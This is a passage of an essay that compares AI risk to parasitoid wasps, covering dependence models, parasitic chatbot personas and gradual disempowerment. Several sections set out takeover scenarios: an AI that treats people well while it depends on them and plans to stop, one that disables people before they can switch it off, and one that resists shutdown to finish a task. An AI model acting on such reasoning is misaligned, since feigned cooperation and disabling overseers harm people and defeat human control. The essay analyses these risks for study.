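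p ln(f + h) + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf)

This is highest when

f = p/c − (1 − p)h

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number, and at one if it gives more than one.

Suppose a failure occurs in 2 percent of cycles and helping people uses 10 percent of a copy's resources. A lineage that cannot restore itself at all does best if 20 percent of its copies help. The best share falls to about 10 percent if the lineage can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, and to zero if it can do so more than about a fifth as well. A lineage in the last case could still recover far better with human assistance, but the benefit would no longer justify the resources used to earn it. In this model, therefore, a lineage can stop treating people well long before it stops depending on them.

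People also have to tell helpful copies from unhelpful ones. With the same figures and no self-restoration, selection favours helping only if people restore more than about 86 percent of the helpful copies and less than 14 percent of the others. Benefits that reach every AI lineage, such as a larger and more skilled human workforce, give the helpful lineages no advantage. Lo and Zhao add that people may stop making the effort to tell copies apart, because those who don't make it share the benefits.

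Complete dependence does offer one firmer protection. If AI cannot restore itself at all, a shrinking human population restores fewer copies, so AI becomes scarcer and does less harm before the last people are gone. Parasitoid populations face a similar check when their hosts become rare. For humans, this check protects the existence of a population but not its size or welfare, and it fails if AI can grow without human help.

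The model assumes that copies which do not help people harm them. It also treats competition among AI lineages as natural selection, which the philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that companies and users decide which systems to copy, so AI resembles a domesticated animal more than a wild one. He argues that selfish traits would evolve only if AIs escaped and reproduced without human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that farmers breed cattle for milk, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other species. Boudry replies that chess computers now play far better than any person but have not become harder to control.

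### Parasites in writing about AI

Few writers on AI use parasitoids as a comparison. Risk & Reward's *Parasite*, a marketing newsletter, is a rare example of a text that discusses a parasitic wasp alongside AI. It uses cuckoo wasps, which lay their eggs among the young of other insects, to illustrate a warning against using AI for customer service. Writers on AI more often choose parasites that change their host's behaviour, and use them to discuss manipulation.

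In 2025 Adele Lopez applied the term "parasitic AI" to chatbots that reinforce their users' delusions. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* proposes extending the term to any system that uses people as vehicles for its goals. It compares those people to ants infected with the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which climb to a suitable height before the fungus grows out of their heads. Discussion continued in 2026 about parasitic personas, chatbot characters that spread when users post text that brings out the same character in other conversations. The parasite here is best understood as the pattern of text, so a persona can seem friendly even if the pattern harms its users as it spreads. Such a pattern needs people to pass it on, and it has no stage like the one at which a parasitoid leaves its host.

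*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of comparisons for thirteen kinds of AI risk, uses phages and the same ant fungus to illustrate how an AI might rewrite people's values, and cuckoos to illustrate deception. Its closest parallels to the dependence argument are human. The sultans of Egypt bought the Mamluks as boys from the steppe, cut them off from their families and trained them as soldiers who had no support except the court. When a sultan died during a war, the Mamluks held the army, the forts and the treasury, and within a few years they had removed the dynasty. They stopped depending on the court once they controlled what it had provided. They took over the state but did not kill its population.

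Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) likens dangerous AIs to an invasive species and warns that people could become a "second-class species". An invader need not depend on the animals it displaces, so this comparison doesn't address what happens when one species stops needing another. *The Creative Parasite* instead casts people as parasites living inside an economy run by AI. They are protected because it is expensive to build robots that can cope with untidy, unpredictable places as well as people can.

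Optimists about AI also draw examples from biology. Powerful parties with different aims often settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops, but they avoid jellyfish and hardly think about plankton. A more capable AI would be better at fighting people, but also at cooperating with them or staying out of their way, so greater ability alone need not make conflict more likely. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* goes further and treats cooperation as the state that complex systems tend towards. In Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the writer Gregory Stock argues that people are so useful that a future AI would have no need to get rid of them.

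An AI's indifference to people would not guarantee their safety, since people have wiped out rainforest species to which they were indifferent. Many pairs of species live in peace because they want different things or rarely meet, but an AI that was expanding its supply of power, metals and land would compete with people for all three.

### Matching the parts

The table sets out the comparison with a parasitoid wasp in its most direct form.

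| Part | Parasitoid wasp | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Host | One caterpillar | Humanity |
| Dependence | Food and shelter during growth | Electricity, repairs, chips and skilled work |
| Egression | The larva cuts its way out | Machines take over the last human tasks |
| Killing | The larva eats the host or leaves it unable to recover | The AI attacks people or takes what they live on |
| Next generation | Needs new caterpillars | May need nobody |

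In the first row, humanity can correspond to either a single caterpillar or the whole species. A parasitoid normally kills the caterpillar it grows in but rarely eliminates the species, so the comparison is alarming on the first reading and fairly reassuring on the second. Boudry takes the second reading and argues that even escaped AIs would probably not end the world, because parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. But there is only one humanity, so its death would be both the death of a host and the extinction of a host species. Boudry also mentions early humans as an exception, because they drove many large animals extinct. Humans have unusual intelligence and technology, and people fear that AI could resemble them in this respect. Boudry replies that escaped AIs would face opponents with AIs of their own.

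Unlike a caterpillar, people can choose which AI systems to build, run and repair. They can also come to depend on AI, whereas a caterpillar needs nothing from the parasitoid larva. According to *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, OpenAI tried to withdraw its model GPT-4o and brought it back after users protested. A host that relied on its parasite in this way would have more trouble getting rid of it.

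The dependence also differs in kind, because a larva needs food and gets it by eating the host, whereas an AI needs people's work, such as running a power station, which does not use them up. The most common reason parasitoids kill therefore does not apply to AI. *Toxoneuron* kills its caterpillar by eating it, and the caterpillars that guard cocoons seem to die of what the wasps did to them earlier, not of a separate attack. Popular accounts can obscure this. Zimmer (2004), in *The Loom’s Celebrity Edition*, describes wasp larvae that crawl out of their host and leave it to die, as if they had finished with it.

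An AI that no longer needed people would have one less reason to spare them, but it would still need a reason to harm them. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, offers one on the podcast Clearer Thinking. If an AI does not care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, he argues, people tend to die as a side effect. On this account, the conflict over resources exists from the start, and the AI's need for human labour only restrains the conflict.

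An AI might also disable people to protect itself, because they might switch it off or build a competitor. The hornworm's loss of appetite is a fairly good parallel, since it keeps the hornworm from eating the wasps' cocoons when the wasps are most exposed. Such an AI would gain most from disabling people while they could still stop it, which might be before it could manage without them. The motive would weaken once they could no longer stop it, so the most dangerous time need not be when the AI becomes independent.

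*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the idea that AI would want to enslave or exterminate anyone. It argues that a desire to dominate is typical of organisms shaped by natural selection, whereas developers select AI for usefulness, which tends to make it submissive and flattering. If that is right, an AI would have no inborn hostility, but Soares's side effect does not require any. An AI could also want to avoid being switched off simply because it had a task to finish.

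A parasitoid larva leaves its host in a single event, while an AI could become independent of people one task at a time. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the remaining people are still essential. People would have longer to respond than a caterpillar does, but no clear signal of when to do so. Stockpiles would make the point of independence even harder to identify, because an AI could run for some years on chips that people had made, much as an adult hairworm lives on what it took from its cricket.

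The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because a wasp species needs hosts to produce its next generation, while a self-sufficient AI could outlive people. Such an AI would be more like a parasitoid with several host species, which in population models can eliminate one host and live on the others. In those models, the host disappears because the wasps keep attacking it after they no longer depend on it. To eliminate people in the same way, an AI would also have to keep doing something harmful to them.

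When wasp lineages stopped relying on living hosts, their effect on other insects depended on whether they turned to pollen, as bees did, or to prey, as ants did. The corresponding question about AI is what resources a self-sufficient system would use and whether people would need them too.

The largest difference may be that wasps inherit the timing of when they kill their hosts, whereas an AI might plan it. An AI could work out that it needed people, treat them well and plan to stop once it no longer needed them. People could then learn little from its good behaviour in the meantime, since a well-disposed AI would behave the same way. Foresight could also protect people. Such an AI could see that killing them too early would be fatal to itself, and it might keep them alive as insurance against breakdowns it could not predict.

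### People kept alive without control of their future

If an AI continued to need people, a parasitic castrator such as *Sacculina* would be a closer model than a parasitoid. The human counterpart of castration could be AI systems taking over the decisions and resources with which people would have shaped the future, even if people stayed fertile and lived long, comfortable lives.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces human work and thought. This would happen partly because voting and consumer choice would become weaker means of control. Cotra and Lee debate a harsher version, in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people carry cameras and follow its instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade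 or more before robots could replace everyone, but doubts that people would put up with it.

Evidence from parasitic castrators suggests that a parasite's lasting need for its host can favour a long life for the host without otherwise benefiting it. Worker wasps carrying a female *Xenos*, which never leaves its host, far outlived those carrying a male, but did not breed. By the same reasoning, an AI that needed skilled workers would have reason to keep them healthy and perhaps to educate them. It would also need more of them in the next generation so, unlike a castrator, it might encourage them to have children. But its need for them would give it no similar reason to let them decide what the work was for.

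It is doubtful that such an arrangement could last. Unlike *Sacculina*, which cannot learn to live without crabs, an AI might learn to live without people. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that those who hand more decisions to AI will outcompete those who don't, until people have lost control, then most of their resources, and finally their lives. Lo and Zhao's model can end the same way if AI can grow without human help. Stock, by contrast, expects people to remain useful, and Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and people to do the rest for a long time.

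These views differ mainly over whether human work will always be worth its cost. At the stage Cotra calls supremacy, it would not be, and neither Stock's argument nor the castrator model would then give any reason to expect people to be protected. Before that stage, people could still withhold their work, which a host crab cannot do, so the castrators are a poor guide to how much people could obtain that way.

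### What one precedent can establish

A single real case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Parasitoids show that one living thing can need another, keep it alive for a time and still kill it. Anyone who holds that a party is safe as long as another depends on it has to explain the beetle larva that the wasp *Spathius* paralyses within moments. The hornworm, which goes on eating with wasp larvae inside it, is a similar problem for anyone who takes months of good treatment as proof of lasting safety.

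They do not establish how likely an AI is to do the same. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses according to how probable it is under each:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if AI would kill people / probability of the evidence if it would not)

Parasitoid wasps appeared more than 200 million years before computers and would exist however AI turned out. Their existence is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is one and the odds do not change. The wasps could change the odds only by supporting a general rule about dependent parties that also applied to AI.

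Counting cases does not solve this problem, because the result depends on which cases are counted. Counting only parasitoids would lead to the conclusion that the host nearly always dies, while counting every pair of species would lead to the conclusion that species rarely affect each other. The parasitoid wasps probably count as a single case, since they seem to have inherited the habit from one ancestor. Relations of avoidance and indifference are very common, but many are between species that hardly meet.

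An estimate for AI has to come mostly from evidence about AI, such as whether a system pursues long-term goals that conflict with people's and whether people would notice it preparing to do without them. Researchers could also start measuring now how many people are still needed to keep AI running, which Cotra wants someone to track.
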